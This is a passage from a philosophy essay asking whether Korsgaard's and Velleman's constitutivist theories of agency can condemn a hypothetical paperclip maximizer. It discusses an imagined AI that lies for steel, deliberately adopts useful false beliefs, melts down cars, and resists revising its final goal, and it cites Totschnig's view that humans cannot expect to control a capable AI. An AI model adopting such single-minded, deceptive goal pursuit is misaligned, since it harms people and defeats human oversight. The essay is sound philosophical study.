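Korsgaard supports premise 3 with a dilemma. Either the agent identifies with her principle of choice or she doesn't. If she doesn't, the principle is just another force in her, alongside the desires it was supposed to help her choose between, and she can only watch to see what happens.

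To illustrate premise 4, suppose a woman stays home from a meeting because she has a headache. If she regards the headache as a reason, she thinks it would also be a reason tomorrow, unless something is different tomorrow. Suppose she instead says that the headache justifies staying home today but has no bearing on any other day, however similar, and that nothing makes today special. Then her "principle" seems only to restate that the headache made her want to stay home and she did.

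The principle can be complex. Korsgaard distinguishes universality from generality, so the woman's principle may mention how bad the headache is, how dull the meeting will be and who else is going. It can also be provisional, so if she later thinks of something she had overlooked, she may revise it, as long as she has a reason to.

A critic could still question premise 4. The woman's memories, character and other desires might all contribute to a decision she regards as having no implications for tomorrow, and then she, not just her headache, seems to have made it. Korsgaard has to make the strong claim that only a general principle could make a person distinct from her impulses. But the emptiness objection doesn't depend on refuting this claim, because the maximizer never wills particularistically. It melts down a car because this will produce more paperclips, and it would do the same to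 any other car in the same circumstances. If it leaves the next car alone, it can say what is different about that car.

### Which law?

In this argument, a "universal" principle is one that covers other occasions on which the same agent acts, whereas in Kant's tests of false promises it is one that everybody acts on. A principle can be universal in one sense but not the other, and Korsgaard had already drawn this distinction in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996).

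There she starts from the human ability to reflect. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. To answer, she needs a principle, but if anything outside her will imposed the principle, her will would not be free. So her will must give itself a law, and the only requirement is that it be a law. Korsgaard uses the name "categorical imperative" only for this requirement. The *moral law* is more specific. It rules out any maxim that rational beings could not all agree to follow in a workable scheme of cooperation.

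Korsgaard says that her argument establishes the categorical imperative but not the moral law, because it doesn't settle what the law must range over. Someone who treats each desire as a reason when it arises has a law that ranges over the desires of the moment, and behaves like what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton. An egoist's law ranges over the interests of his whole life. Only a law that ranges over every rational being is the moral law. So the egoist meets the categorical imperative, and even the person who acts like a wanton has a principle. Korsgaard accepts that up to this point her argument is "formal, and in one sense empty".

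An example Korsgaard takes from Plato shows how much depends on the range of the law. A man has borrowed a weapon, and his maxim is to refuse to return it because he wants it for himself. Korsgaard thinks this maxim is bad because of how the act and the purpose fit together, although neither is wrong by itself. He could rightly refuse to return the weapon if its owner had gone mad and might hurt someone, and he could rightly keep his own weapon because he wants it. But she says that whether a maxim can serve as a law depends on how the agent thinks of himself. If the man thinks of himself only as the steward of his own interests, he can will it as a law for his whole life that he keeps whatever he has borrowed when this is to his advantage, but he can't will it as a law for a community in which people lend each other things.

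The maximizer's law is to do whatever will produce the most paperclips. It isn't an egoist's law, since the maximizer doesn't care about its own interests, but it governs every choice the maximizer makes. So the maximizer also meets the categorical imperative in Korsgaard's restricted sense.

In a footnote in *Sources*, Korsgaard says that her earlier defence of Kant, a 1985 article, didn't distinguish the categorical imperative from the moral law, and that its arguments show only that the moral law has content. Those arguments ruled out the cruder lies a maximizer might tell to get steel. If they concern the moral law, an agent bound only by the categorical imperative has no reason yet to ask what would happen if everyone lied for steel. The argument from unity therefore doesn't limit even how the maximizer pursues its goal, except by requiring some consistent policy.

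Korsgaard argues for the moral law by appealing to what she calls practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a mother, a psychiatrist or a member of a religion. A practical identity gives a person reasons, and it creates obligations by forbidding certain acts. Someone who thinks of herself as a citizen of a community of all rational beings has the moral law as her own law. Korsgaard argues further, from the value of humanity and from the public nature of reasons, that everyone is committed to thinking this way. Fyfe defends the theory of agency behind Korsgaard's view, but in *Constructing Our Moral World* (2023) regards the extension from one's own choices to everybody's as the most problematic premise in Korsgaard's case for Kantian ethics.

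### Plato's defective souls

Unity might exclude some final goals even without these further arguments, if some laws unify an agent better than others. The person who acts like a wanton has a law but may not have much unity. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard develops this thought through the defective cities and souls of the *Republic*. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, lists the principles that govern these souls: honour in the timocratic, prudence in the oligarchic, wantonness in the democratic and obsession in the tyrannical. Korsgaard thinks only the just soul is unified under all circumstances.

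Luck could hold some of these souls together for a while. A man who lives for honour can act as one person as long as he never has to choose between deserving honour and receiving it. Someone who restrains his appetites for the sake of a comfortable old age may lose control of them when he learns that he won't have one. The democratic soul is the least stable, because its plans last only until a stronger desire arises. Its rule is to do whatever it now wants. This is a principle in name, but it comes close to particularistic willing because it leaves each decision to whichever impulse is present.

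The tyrannical soul doesn't drift in this way. In *Tyrannized Souls*, Johnstone reads Plato's tyrannical man as ruled by a single, persistent and powerful desire. He rejects the suggestions that what rules the man is a set of lawless appetites, sexual desire or a lust for power. His description could also describe the maximizer, whose ruling desire is for paperclips.

The constitutional model gives Korsgaard a reason to call such a soul defective. In a city, one form of injustice is taking over someone else's office, as when a president goes to war without the approval the constitution requires. In the soul, reason's office is to rule for the good of the whole person. If an appetite takes over that office, the person may act consistently, but one part of her is ruling the rest. Korsgaard can therefore deny that consistency amounts to unity. Similarly, a city under a dictator may be quiet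 for decades, but we might still hesitate to attribute the dictator's wars to its citizens.

### Is the maximizer a tyrant?

If unity means holding together under all circumstances, the paperclip maximizer is highly unified. Comfort, pain and insults can't influence what it does unless they affect the number of paperclips. It would let someone melt it down if this produced more paperclips in the long run, and that would end its unity. But Korsgaard can hardly object to this, because she thinks a person may prefer death to violating the identity they live by.

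Korsgaard's complaint about usurpation fits a human obsession better than it fits a paperclip maximizer. A gambler with an obsession still wants to sleep, loves his children and would like to keep his house. When the obsession rules him, it overrides these other concerns, and we can understand the claim that he isn't acting as a whole. The maximizer has no other concerns to override. It has subordinate aims, such as keeping its furnaces running, because they help it make paperclips. If ruling for the good of the whole means taking all of an agent's concerns into account, the maximizer's reason does this every time it calculates.

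A Korsgaardian might look for circumstances in which the maximizer would lose its unity. Suppose a fault makes it want stamps for their own sake as well as paperclips. Its old law doesn't specify how many paperclips a stamp is worth, so it may begin to waver. A just person seems better placed, because her unity lies in how she decides rather than in what she wants, so she can acquire a new desire and remain one person.

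But the just person also needs a way to weigh her ends against each other, and Korsgaard's principles don't supply one. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, points out that the hypothetical imperative requires an agent to take the means to her ends but doesn't specify how to combine those ends. The categorical imperative excludes some maxims but doesn't rank the rest. Korsgaard herself speaks of a "missing principle" here. If a just woman wants to paint and to study law but has time for only one, neither imperative helps her choose as long as both pursuits are permissible, whereas a maximizer with a single goal never has to weigh one end against another.

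The charge of obsession also applies too widely. The rescue planner, whose only final goal is to save as many lives as possible, has one ruling desire too. A Kantian may be willing to call her defective as well, but then the objection is to having a single final goal, whatever it is. It would not apply to an agent that cared about paperclips and stamps and had settled from the start that a stamp is worth three paperclips. Korsgaard could reply that this agent is obsessed with a combination of the two. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that anyone with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if she were maximizing a single quantity, so a generous woman who consistently balances her friends, her work and her garden would also count as obsessed with a combination. An obsession must therefore be more than a consistent ranking with one thing at the top.

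Pauer-Studer similarly objects that people who do evil often reflect carefully on their plans and may be well-unified agents by Korsgaard's own description. She adds that if the categorical imperative is the law of every autonomous will, Korsgaard can't explain bad action as adopting the wrong law, because such a will has no other law to adopt. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, also argues that Korsgaard's account doesn't deal adequately with evil.

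Korsgaard can partly answer Pauer-Studer with her own distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law. The tyrant's law can be a law, and so meet the categorical imperative, while violating the moral law. But this answer doesn't work against the maximizer. If the maximizer's principle is a genuine law, then it meets the requirement Korsgaard defends in her argument against particularistic willing, and any defect in it must come from something other than a lack of unity. If Korsgaard says the principle isn't a genuine law, she needs to explain why not, since it covers every occasion and the maximizer never makes an exception to it.

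### Cummiskey's consequentialist

Cummiskey reaches a related conclusion. He supposes that Korsgaard's derivation of morality from agency succeeds, and asks why a unified agent couldn't still be a consequentialist, someone who thinks that people should do whatever has the best results. A consequentialist acts on a principle that covers every occasion, so she doesn't engage in particularistic willing. Her principle also produces no practical contradiction when everyone adopts it, because if everyone promoted the good, there would be more of it.

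Korsgaard does have reasons for rejecting consequentialism. She thinks it appeals mainly to people who, like Mill, regard an action as a way of producing something. On her view, an action consists of an act done for the sake of an end, and the relation between the two justifies it. This view removes one motive for consequentialism, as Cummiskey agrees, but it doesn't rule out justifying an act by its results when the agent acts for the sake of those results.

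Korsgaard also argues that truth comes before utility in a person's own thinking. A utilitarian thinks that truth matters only because it is useful, but to find out whether some truth is useful, she has to tell herself the truth about its usefulness. Korsgaard concludes that the principle of utility can't be what basically unifies her. Cummiskey replies that this concerns how the utilitarian must deliberate, not what makes her acts right. He adds that a Kantian faces the same regress, since she has to know the truth about whether a maxim is universalizable.

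The maximizer can accept that truth comes first in deliberation. Suppose an eccentric offers it a thousand tons of steel if it will sincerely believe that the earth is flat, and the belief would do no harm to its later plans. The maximizer first works out, correctly, that the false belief would serve its goal, and then arranges to acquire it. If it always refused to acquire useful false beliefs, it would be treating truth as a final goal, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't show that it must.

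The best Korsgaardian answer is that an agent has to reach the end by reasoning. Korsgaard says that maximizing satisfaction, or any other overall good, is a substantive end, so a principle of promoting it is a substantive principle. If an agent simply starts from such a principle, it can't have the authority of a principle that belongs to the form of willing itself. Cummiskey accepts that the good his consequentialist promotes must come out of correct moral reasoning, and he notes that Kant thought one's own perfection and the happiness of others were ends of this kind. If there are such ends, reason might require people to promote them as effectively as they can. Kant would limit this by strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, but Cummiskey says that a Kantian has to argue for these limits and can't assume them.

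So Cummiskey's criticism only partly supports the maximizer. If he is right, an agent can maximize, or have a single overriding aim, and still be unified. But he doesn't claim that any end is compatible with unity, and nobody has suggested that correct moral reasoning leads to the goal of making paperclips. A Korsgaardian can therefore accept that Cummiskey's consequentialist is a good agent and still deny that the maximizer is one.

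But this answer no longer relies on unity, since an agent can be unified around an end it never reasoned its way to, as the maximizer is. It also isn't enough to say that the maximizer's desire for paperclips came from outside, perhaps from whoever built it, because human desires come from biology and upbringing. Pendlebury, in *The Kantian's Desire*, defends Korsgaard's picture of reflection by arguing that reason can give a desire weight in deliberation even if the desire originated outside reason. The maximizer could say that it has considered its desire for paperclips and endorsed it.

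Korsgaard would want to know how the maximizer considered its desire for paperclips. In the 1999 essay she imagines a will for which pleasure is a law. Once it knows that an act would bring pleasure, it acts without deciding anything further. An autonomous will also asks whether to make acting for that pleasure its law. The maximizer asks this question about its desire for paperclips, but answers it by working out whether endorsing the desire would lead to more paperclips. If that way of answering isn't good enough, it is because the maximizer lacks autonomy, however unified it may be.

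## Autonomy and the value of one's own agency

Whether the maximizer lacks autonomy depends on what "autonomy" means. The word can mean acting without outside control, endorsing one's motives on reflection, or choosing one's own final goals.

### What the maximizer can and can't do for itself

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without anyone directing it. A self-driving car that picks its own route and brakes for a cyclist is autonomous in this sense, even though people decided where it should go and that it should get there safely. The maximizer easily meets this standard, because it works out for itself how to obtain wire, and we can suppose that nobody supervises it.

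An agent can act without supervision and still never consider whether its motives are good. Harry Frankfurt's wanton has no second-order volitions, meaning it has no view about which of its desires should move it to act. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wants not to act on the craving has such a view, and so does the paperclip maximizer, since it endorses its desire for paperclips.

Although it may seem like cheating for the maximizer to judge this desire by counting paperclips, Korsgaard describes a respectable view with a similar structure, which Bernard Williams found in Aristotle. On this view, a person of good character judges that character partly from the ethical point of view it gives her. As long as her other needs and capacities don't conflict with her character, she can approve of it from every point of view that makes a claim on her, including the ethical one. The maximizer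 also approves of its desire from every point of view it has, though it has only one.

Kant meant something stronger by autonomy, that the will gives itself its own law. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) explains this as deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. The maximizer may seem to lack this kind of autonomy, because it has no standard other than paperclips for deciding whether to keep wanting them. Korsgaard's regress argument would provide one, because it concludes that every agent must value its own capacity to set ends.

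### The regress to one's own humanity

The argument builds on Korsgaard's accounts of reflection and of practical identity, the description under which a person values herself. In outline:

1. A reflective agent can't act on a desire merely because she has it. She has to regard it as a reason.
2. Whether she regards it as a reason depends on her practical identity.
3. A particular identity, such as being a psychiatrist, gives her reasons only while she treats it as important, and she can always question whether it is.
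4. If she treated no identity as important, she would have no reasons and couldn't act.
5. She needs some identity or other because she is a reflective being who has to set her own ends. Korsgaard, following Kant, calls this capacity her humanity. So her humanity is the source of all her reasons.
6. So if she values anything at all, she must value her own humanity.

Korsgaard illustrates the later steps with a communitarian, who thinks people need close ties to a family, a community or a tradition. When he urges others to keep up such ties because human life is meaningless without them, he is speaking for all human beings, and his reason doesn't come from his own community. He now thinks of himself as an animal that needs to live in a community, and he treats that description as a source of reasons too.

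The maximizer has humanity in this sense, so the argument applies to it. The conclusion concerns only an agent's own humanity. Korsgaard needs a further argument to extend it to the humanity of others, and so does Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive morality from agency in a similar way.

Suppose the argument succeeds, and that "value" in step 6 means valuing something for its own sake. Then paperclips can't be the only thing the maximizer values for its own sake, and the argument excludes its goal as defective. But an agent with two final goals, paperclips and its own continued capacity to set ends, would pass. The rescue planner would be defective for the same reason as the maximizer, because she would die to save two strangers and, apart from counting her own life as one among many, she treats her agency as a means.

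### Cohen's Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, one of the philosophers who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, objected to the earlier part of the argument. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and has no interest in morality. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to run away, the Mafioso steels himself by remembering who he is. He seems to reflect, find himself bound and do as he must, just as a decent person does. If obligations come from practical identities, the Mafioso is apparently obligated to commit murder.

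Korsgaard can accept that the Mafioso's code binds him in a way. On her view, people's more particular identities still give them obligations even after they recognise that their humanity is more fundamental, and these obligations can conflict with moral ones. But she replies to Cohen that the Mafioso stopped reflecting too soon.

In her lectures, Korsgaard describes a lawyer going through the papers of a rich client who has left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She would disapprove of herself if she suppressed the new will. But she has read Hume, and she thinks her disapproval only reflects the harm that such acts usually do, whereas this one would do only good. So she sets the disapproval aside and considers doing whatever is useful. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer stops there,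 since she could also ask whether usefulness is a reason. Similarly, the Mafioso asks what honour requires, but not why he should live by honour. If he kept asking, Korsgaard thinks, he would arrive at the value of his own humanity, and eventually at morality.

*Deep Reflection* defends this kind of reply, arguing that critics such as Cohen overlook how often immoral action results from inadequate reflection. But O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that Korsgaard can't adequately justify the resources that agents use to criticise their own identities, so that giving oneself a law becomes arbitrary. If the Mafioso has only his code to answer his further questions with, he may answer that a man without honour is nothing.

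In one respect the maximizer is a harder case than the Mafioso, because we can't accuse it of stopping early. It will consider any question about its desire for paperclips for as long as doing so is worthwhile, and it can follow the regress to the end. Whether this would change its goal depends on the move from step 5 to step 6.

### From the source of reasons to something valuable

The maximizer can agree that it needs some practical identity to act, and that this matters because an agent that couldn't act would make no paperclips. It therefore values its capacity to set ends, but only as a means, and would still let someone melt it down if that produced more paperclips.

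Korsgaard would say that the maximizer has the order of explanation backwards. It values its agency for the sake of paperclips, but on her view paperclips matter only because some agent has made them its end. In a 1986 paper on Kant's Formula of Humanity, she described the capacity for rational choice as the unconditioned condition of all value and concluded that agents must value that capacity.

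Many readers didn't see why the condition of all value has to be valuable itself, and Erkan (2025) sets out several of their objections in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*. Andrea Sangiovanni grants, for the sake of argument, that to value something is to endorse it on reflection, but he denies it follows that reflective endorsement, or the capacity for it, is valuable. Describing what people do when they value things doesn't explain what makes anything good. Erkan compares this to a painter, who can make a canvas blue without being blue. Paul Guyer objects that if an agent must do something to be an agent, she can still ask why she should care about being one. He thinks Korsgaard can answer only by taking the value of rational agency, or something like it, as basic.

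Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives a new answer based on what it is to value a person. She no longer relies on the general claim that a condition of all value must be valuable. Valuing a person normally consists in treating that person's choices and interests as worth promoting or respecting. Someone who pursues her own interests just because they are hers treats herself this way, so she already values herself, even if she has never thought about it.

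This fits many ordinary choices. A man who spends his afternoon building a model railway probably thinks it worth doing only because he enjoys it, and so he treats what matters to him as mattering. But it fits some deeper commitments less well. A mother doesn't usually think that her daughter's health matters only because she cares about it. If she learned that she would stop caring next year, she would still want her daughter to be well after that. The maximizer's attitude to paperclips is similar, since it wants paperclips to exist after it has gone, when it will no longer care about anything.

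Korsgaard could say that the mother and the maximizer are both wrong about where value comes from, since she rejects the realist view that things have value independently of anyone's valuing them. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that the maximizer must value itself. It could accept that nothing is valuable until someone values it and still want paperclips to exist, whether or not anyone values them. Similarly, a person can coherently leave money to preserve an island that nobody will ever visit without believing in mind-independent value.

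Korsgaard's new account also makes it easier for the maximizer to count as valuing its own humanity. She distinguishes valuing humanity as a property from valuing it as a standing. A woman who values her intelligence as a property may protect it by avoiding drugs that damage the brain and develop it by solving mathematical problems. Citizenship gives a person a standing, such as the right to vote. Korsgaard thinks Kant's argument concerns standing. On this reading, an agent claims the right to confer value on an end whenever she makes a choice, somewhat as a citizen casts a vote.

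Korsgaard says that, as far as this standing is concerned, an agent is entitled to confer value on "anything whatever". She asks why a human being shouldn't confer value on her own demise, provided that she breaches no other duty. If so, the maximizer exercises its standing when it decides to make paperclips, and again when it agrees to be melted down. It also treats its choices as binding on its future self, as Korsgaard thinks agents do. An author who has decided to write a book can drop it if she concludes that it isn't worth the effort, but not merely because she doesn't feel like working on it today. The maximizer never abandons a plan merely because it doesn't feel like carrying it out.

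Korsgaard wants to keep some duties to oneself, and she suggests that agents should value the standing itself. On this view, developing one's talents is like becoming a well-informed voter, and avoiding too much alcohol is like not going to the polls drunk. The paperclip maximizer would do both, but as a means to making paperclips. To show that it should also value its standing for its own sake, Korsgaard relies on her claim that agents must regard their moral nature as a practical identity. Making choices does not by itself give the maximizer a reason to accept that claim.

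So step 6 has a weak reading and a strong one. If valuing one's humanity just means treating one's chosen ends as worth pursuing, the argument may well succeed, but the maximizer already does this, so its goal isn't ruled out. If it means refusing to treat one's agency as a mere means, the goal is ruled out, but the argument is circular. Korsgaard's own remarks about valuing support this diagnosis. She says that anyone who values a thing must act differently because of it in some imaginable circumstance. The maximizer already acts differently whenever its agency is useful. The strong reading requires it to do so even when its agency isn't useful, and nothing in steps 1 to 5 implies that.

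(Korsgaard mentions one further way in which people treat themselves as ends. They take what is good for them, such as food or freedom from pain, to be good absolutely. But she doesn't think that rational beings claim this status merely as rational beings. An agent with no interest in its own welfare could therefore be fully rational without claiming it.)

Erkan tries to repair Korsgaard's position with the help of Rae Langton, who found a paradox in it. If people are ends in themselves only because they value themselves as such, then a value that is supposed to depend on nothing else seems to depend on something else. Langton suggests that a value can be both conferred and intrinsic if the relation that confers it lies within the person. This may explain how a person who values herself gives herself intrinsic value, but not why the maximizer, which confers value on paperclips and not on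 itself, would have to start valuing itself.

Erkan takes autonomy to include the abilities to set ends, form long-term projects and change what one cares about in response to other agents or to valuable features of the world. The paperclip maximizer has the first two abilities but lacks the third, at least for its final goal. But a critic will ask which features of the world are valuable. If the answer includes people and leaves out paperclips, the standard is no longer formal.

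### How a desire comes to count

Korsgaard might object that without the regress, the maximizer has only an urge to make paperclips and no reason to do so. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what an agent must do before a desire can count in deliberation.

Some philosophers who otherwise sympathise with Korsgaard dislike her image of an agent backing away from her desires. If a desire for a swim is just a force that acts on a woman from outside her reason, they don't see how it could be a reason for her to swim. They prefer to think of desires as expressions of reason, something like judgements that swimming would be good. Pendlebury finds a different explanation in Kant, who says that every finite rational being necessarily has its own happiness as an end. Happiness is roughly the satisfaction of one's inclinations as a system, so that they can be achieved together and take account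 of one's whole life. The desire for a swim comes from outside reason, but it counts in deliberation because swimming could be part of the woman's happiness.

On this reading, the moral law is a separate constraint on what goes into the larger end. A good agent includes only what the law permits, while a bad agent makes her inclinations consistent with one another but ignores the law. The bad agent's inclinations still count in her deliberation, so an agent's desires can affect what she does without her first valuing her own humanity. The maximizer seems to be in the same position, except that it has only one basic inclination and so has little to organise.

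However, Kant also describes happiness as a person's own lasting advantage, and the maximizer would give up any such advantage for more paperclips. If every finite rational being necessarily seeks its own advantage, then neither the maximizer nor the rescue planner is possible. Kant does say that having happiness as an end belongs to the essence of such beings, but a critic can reasonably ask why a being could not set ends and plan for them without caring how its own life goes.

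Pendlebury thinks it isn't obvious whether Korsgaard can use an explanation of this kind. She holds that an agent's ends have no normative status unless some principle assigns them to the agent, which he regards as a departure from Kant. She therefore needs the regress argument, while Kant, as Pendlebury reads him, does not.

### Totschnig and the revision of final goals

Totschnig considers the question in the context of artificial intelligence, where writers commonly argue, as Yudkowsky does about paperclips, that a rational agent would refuse to change its final goal. Totschnig thinks this argument wrongly treats an agent's goals as separate from its understanding of the world. If he is right, learning more could lead an agent to revise its final goal.

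Part of Totschnig's case concerns what a goal means. Suppose the maximizer has used up all the paper and all the people who might use paperclips. It is unclear whether a bent piece of wire that nobody can use is still a paperclip. If it isn't, the maximizer has a reason to keep some paper and some people. Totschnig argues that a technical definition in terms of alloys and dimensions doesn't avoid the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, someone whose instructions mention phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, has to decide what to do when she learns that it doesn't exist.

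These examples show that an agent may have to interpret its goal, but interpreting a goal isn't rejecting it. A maximizer that decides paperclips must be usable still has paperclips as its only final goal, and it will keep people around only because its definition requires them. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) also considers a superintelligent machine that is completely rigid about what a paperclip is. She finds such a machine hard to imagine, but doubts that this proves it couldn't exist.

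Totschnig also argues that an intelligence with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has force only if it furthers some value or principle. It would therefore ask what value its own goal serves, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He expects its original goal to change, whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

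Totschnig's premise is plausible for most goals. Someone running to catch a train should stop if she learns that the meeting she was going to is cancelled. But a final goal doesn't depend on a further goal. The maximizer can say that the value its goal furthers is the existence of paperclips. If Totschnig asks what makes *that* a value, he can ask the same about justice or knowledge. And if values come from an agent's own will, the maximizer's will has already supplied one.

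Dennis agrees that artificial agents may change their goals, but for a different reason. The usual argument that agents will keep their goals assumes that an agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly. No agent can, so it might change its goal by accident. An agent with limited time or memory may also make decisions by methods other than maximising expected utility, and some of these could lead it to change its goal deliberately.

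Accidental changes don't help the constitutivist. If a man loses his faith because of a blow to the head, he hasn't found anything wrong with it. A deliberate change is more relevant, but the agent's reason for making it still matters. If the maximizer adopts a rough decision rule because it has no time for a better one, and the rule happens to make it abandon its goal of making paperclips, that change doesn't show that the goal was defective.

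Dennis also questions whether an agent with a fixed final goal must lack full autonomy. She imagines a machine whose highest goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until there are enough, then chooses something else that people need. Many people would call it fully autonomous, though its highest goal never changes. She adds that if people could give a machine values it couldn't alter, it might be fully autonomous and still reliably friendly. She concedes that autonomy confined to a goal as simple as making paperclips seems very weak. But her machine differs from the paperclip maximizer in the complexity of its goal. A machine with the fixed goal of supplying a changing population of insects with whatever they needed would be just as flexible as hers.

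Even if Totschnig is right that an agent *may* revise its final goal, this doesn't rule out any goal. A monk can be free to leave his order and stay in it for life without any fault in his reasoning. The constitutivist needs at least the claim that the maximizer *must* revise its goal, meaning that keeping it violates a standard of agency. Totschnig sometimes goes beyond "may", as when he says we can be sure that a general artificial intelligence won't pursue just any goal we give it. But this is a prediction, and an agent that proved it wrong would not thereby violate any standard of agency.

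An agent that had to give up paperclips also wouldn't necessarily move towards morality, since it might start maximizing stamps instead. Totschnig doesn't claim that it would. He thinks that people needn't fear a paperclip maximizer, but that they can't expect to control an artificial intelligence as capable as they are, because they can't foresee which values it will arrive at. To show that the maximizer must revise its goal towards morality, a constitutivist would have to identify something that every agent is committed to valuing whatever its goal is, and the regress argument was an attempt to do that.

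## Velleman's aim of intelligibility

Self-understanding may be a better candidate than the value of one's own agency, because an agent can hardly act without some idea of what it is doing. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, starts with someone who is crying uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. Her grief hasn't changed, but she is now aware of it, and crying seems to her what it makes sense to do. If she couldn't think of anything to cry about, she would wonder why she was crying, and her tears would taper off. On Velleman's view, the second bout of crying is an action, unlike the first, which merely happened to her, because a drive towards self-understanding guides it.

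### How the aim guides a choice

Suppose a man is at a party late in the evening. He is tired and wants to go home, and he is also annoyed with a guest who keeps interrupting him. His tiredness could move him to leave, and his annoyance could move him to empty his glass over the guest. He thinks of himself as a mild person who goes to bed early. Leaving makes sense to him because he usually goes home when he is tired. His annoyance would only partly explain emptying the glass, since he isn't very angry and never does such things. So the drive towards self-understanding reinforces his wish to go home and opposes his urge to empty the glass. He decides to leave and does so, knowing what he is doing and why.

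The man still leaves because he is tired. Velleman calls the drive towards self-understanding a second-order motive, which affects how a person acts on her other motives and can only strengthen or oppose them. He compares it to the aim of belief. A rational person aims to believe things only if they are true, without trying to believe as many truths as she can. Similarly, an agent aims to do things only if they make sense, and she needs some other motive for doing them. So the aim of intelligibility doesn't supply a final goal, though it could still rule one out.

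Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, argues that even if this theory is true, it doesn't give Velleman the objective norms he wants. Someone looking for her keys aims to find them, but she needn't have a general aim of finding whatever she looks for. Likewise, a man cooking shrimp Alfredo might aim only to understand his own behaviour with regard to shrimp Alfredo. Different agents would then have different aims, and no single standard would apply to them all. Velleman replies that an aim confined to cooking couldn't help the man decide whether to cook. When he chooses between cooking and doing something else, he aims to do whichever makes more sense.

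This reply also makes the standard more demanding. Katsafanas worried that an agent might be satisfied with understanding herself only a little, but an agent who aims at whatever makes *more* sense has a reason to prefer the more intelligible of two acts.

An agent can have this aim and fail to achieve it, which leaves room for bad actions. In *Teleology and Normativity*, Silverstein (2016) considers this an advantage over Korsgaard's theory, on which whatever makes something an action also makes it a good action. Velleman thinks one such failure, weakness of will, can occur when someone is wrong about his own motives and tries to act on a disposition he doesn't have. For example, a man who believes he is brave might sign up to speak at a meeting and then find that he can't stand up. The maximizer avoids this kind of failure because its beliefs about itself are accurate.

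It may seem implausible that people have this aim whenever they act. Hazlett (2009), reviewing Velleman's *How We Get Along*, describes biting into a bagel with cream cheese and bacon. Eating it makes perfect sense, but he isn't trying to do something that makes sense. He just wants the bagel. Velleman answers a similar worry by saying that the drive works largely unconsciously, and he cites half a century of social psychology. People tend to start believing what experimenters induce them to assert, and to display emotions that experimenters have led them to attribute to themselves. This is evidence that human beings like to be consistent with their pictures of themselves, but it doesn't show that every possible agent must have the same drive.

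### Setiya's simpler account

To support the stronger claim, Velleman argues that the drive explains what is distinctive of action, such as people's knowledge of what they are doing when they act and their being guided by reasons. Kieran Setiya thinks something simpler explains it. According to Silverstein (2010), in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, Setiya holds that a woman who goes for a walk because the weather is fine believes that she is walking for that reason, and that this belief is also like a desire because it helps cause her walk. So she has to know what she is doing and why, but she doesn't need a further drive for self-understanding, and she doesn't have to think that the fine weather justifies her walk.

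Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, quotes Setiya's example of a man who runs out of a burning house in his underwear and leaves his family inside. When someone objects, the man agrees that the danger doesn't justify what he is doing, but says it is still his reason for doing it. If acting for a reason requires no more than this, it is hard to see how to derive a standard of good reasoning from it. Setiya, in *Reasons without Rationalism*, concludes that we can't understand the requirements of practical reason independently of virtues of character such as justice and benevolence.

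Silverstein defends Velleman by arguing that calling a belief "desire-like" only names what needs explaining. A man may believe that he is hiccuping because he ate too fast, but that belief doesn't make him hiccup. Velleman can explain why some beliefs about one's own behaviour do help to cause it. People want to understand what they do, so they are inclined to do what they can already explain. Silverstein also points out that Velleman offers solutions to other puzzles that a theory of action must address, such as how an agent, and not just an event inside her, can bring something about, and how several people can share an intention.

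These replies make the drive more plausible, but they don't make the resulting standard ethical. If the man outside the burning house thinks of himself as a devoted father, he will struggle to make sense of having run away. If he has always known that he is a coward, he would expect himself to run away. The aim of intelligibility therefore seems to give the devoted father a reason to go back in and the coward a reason to keep running.

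Setiya himself can condemn the maximizer directly for being indifferent to other people's suffering, because he thinks that whatever would move a virtuous person to act is a reason to act. But he doesn't derive the virtues from the nature of agency, so a constitutivist can't condemn the maximizer on the same grounds.

### Standards and aims

In the more recent *What's in an Aim?*, Singh accepts that action has a constitutive standard but denies that agents aim at it. Singh directs this criticism at both Velleman and Katsafanas, who treat a constitutive aim as a goal that every agent has.

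Part of the criticism concerns authority. If someone aims to throw a crumpled piece of paper into a bin, she succeeds if it lands there. Silverstein points out that this follows from the meaning of "success" and doesn't give her any reason to throw it. Singh adds that a shared aim explains why its standard of success applies to everyone, but not why that standard has authority over anyone.

Silverstein thinks constitutivists can solve this problem by adopting a reductive account of reasons, on which a reason for action is a consideration that figures in successful practical reasoning. If he is right, and if practical reasoning aims at self-understanding, then a reason for an act is whatever helps the agent make sense of it. But the maximizer's melting down a car makes sense because it would produce more paperclips. On this view, then, the maximizer has a genuine reason to melt the car, and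 its conduct is harder to criticise than it was without Silverstein's account.

Singh also argues that goals are a poor model for attitudes such as belief, using a dilemma from the philosopher Nishi Shah. If believing something involves a disposition to seek the truth, a strong disposition makes wishful thinking hard to explain, while a weak one makes it hard to explain why only evidence counts when a person asks herself what to believe. Velleman himself has given up the view that belief has this kind of aim, though he kept the corresponding view of action. A constitutivist could accept different accounts of belief and action, but Singh thinks it would be surprising if their standards had such different foundations.

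Singh's remaining objection is that goals belong to agents, not to their actions. Constitutivists hoped to find a standard in action itself, but a goal that causes an action is separate from it. So he thinks their view begins to look like an ordinary theory on which reasons depend on what people want, with the added claim that there is one thing everybody wants.

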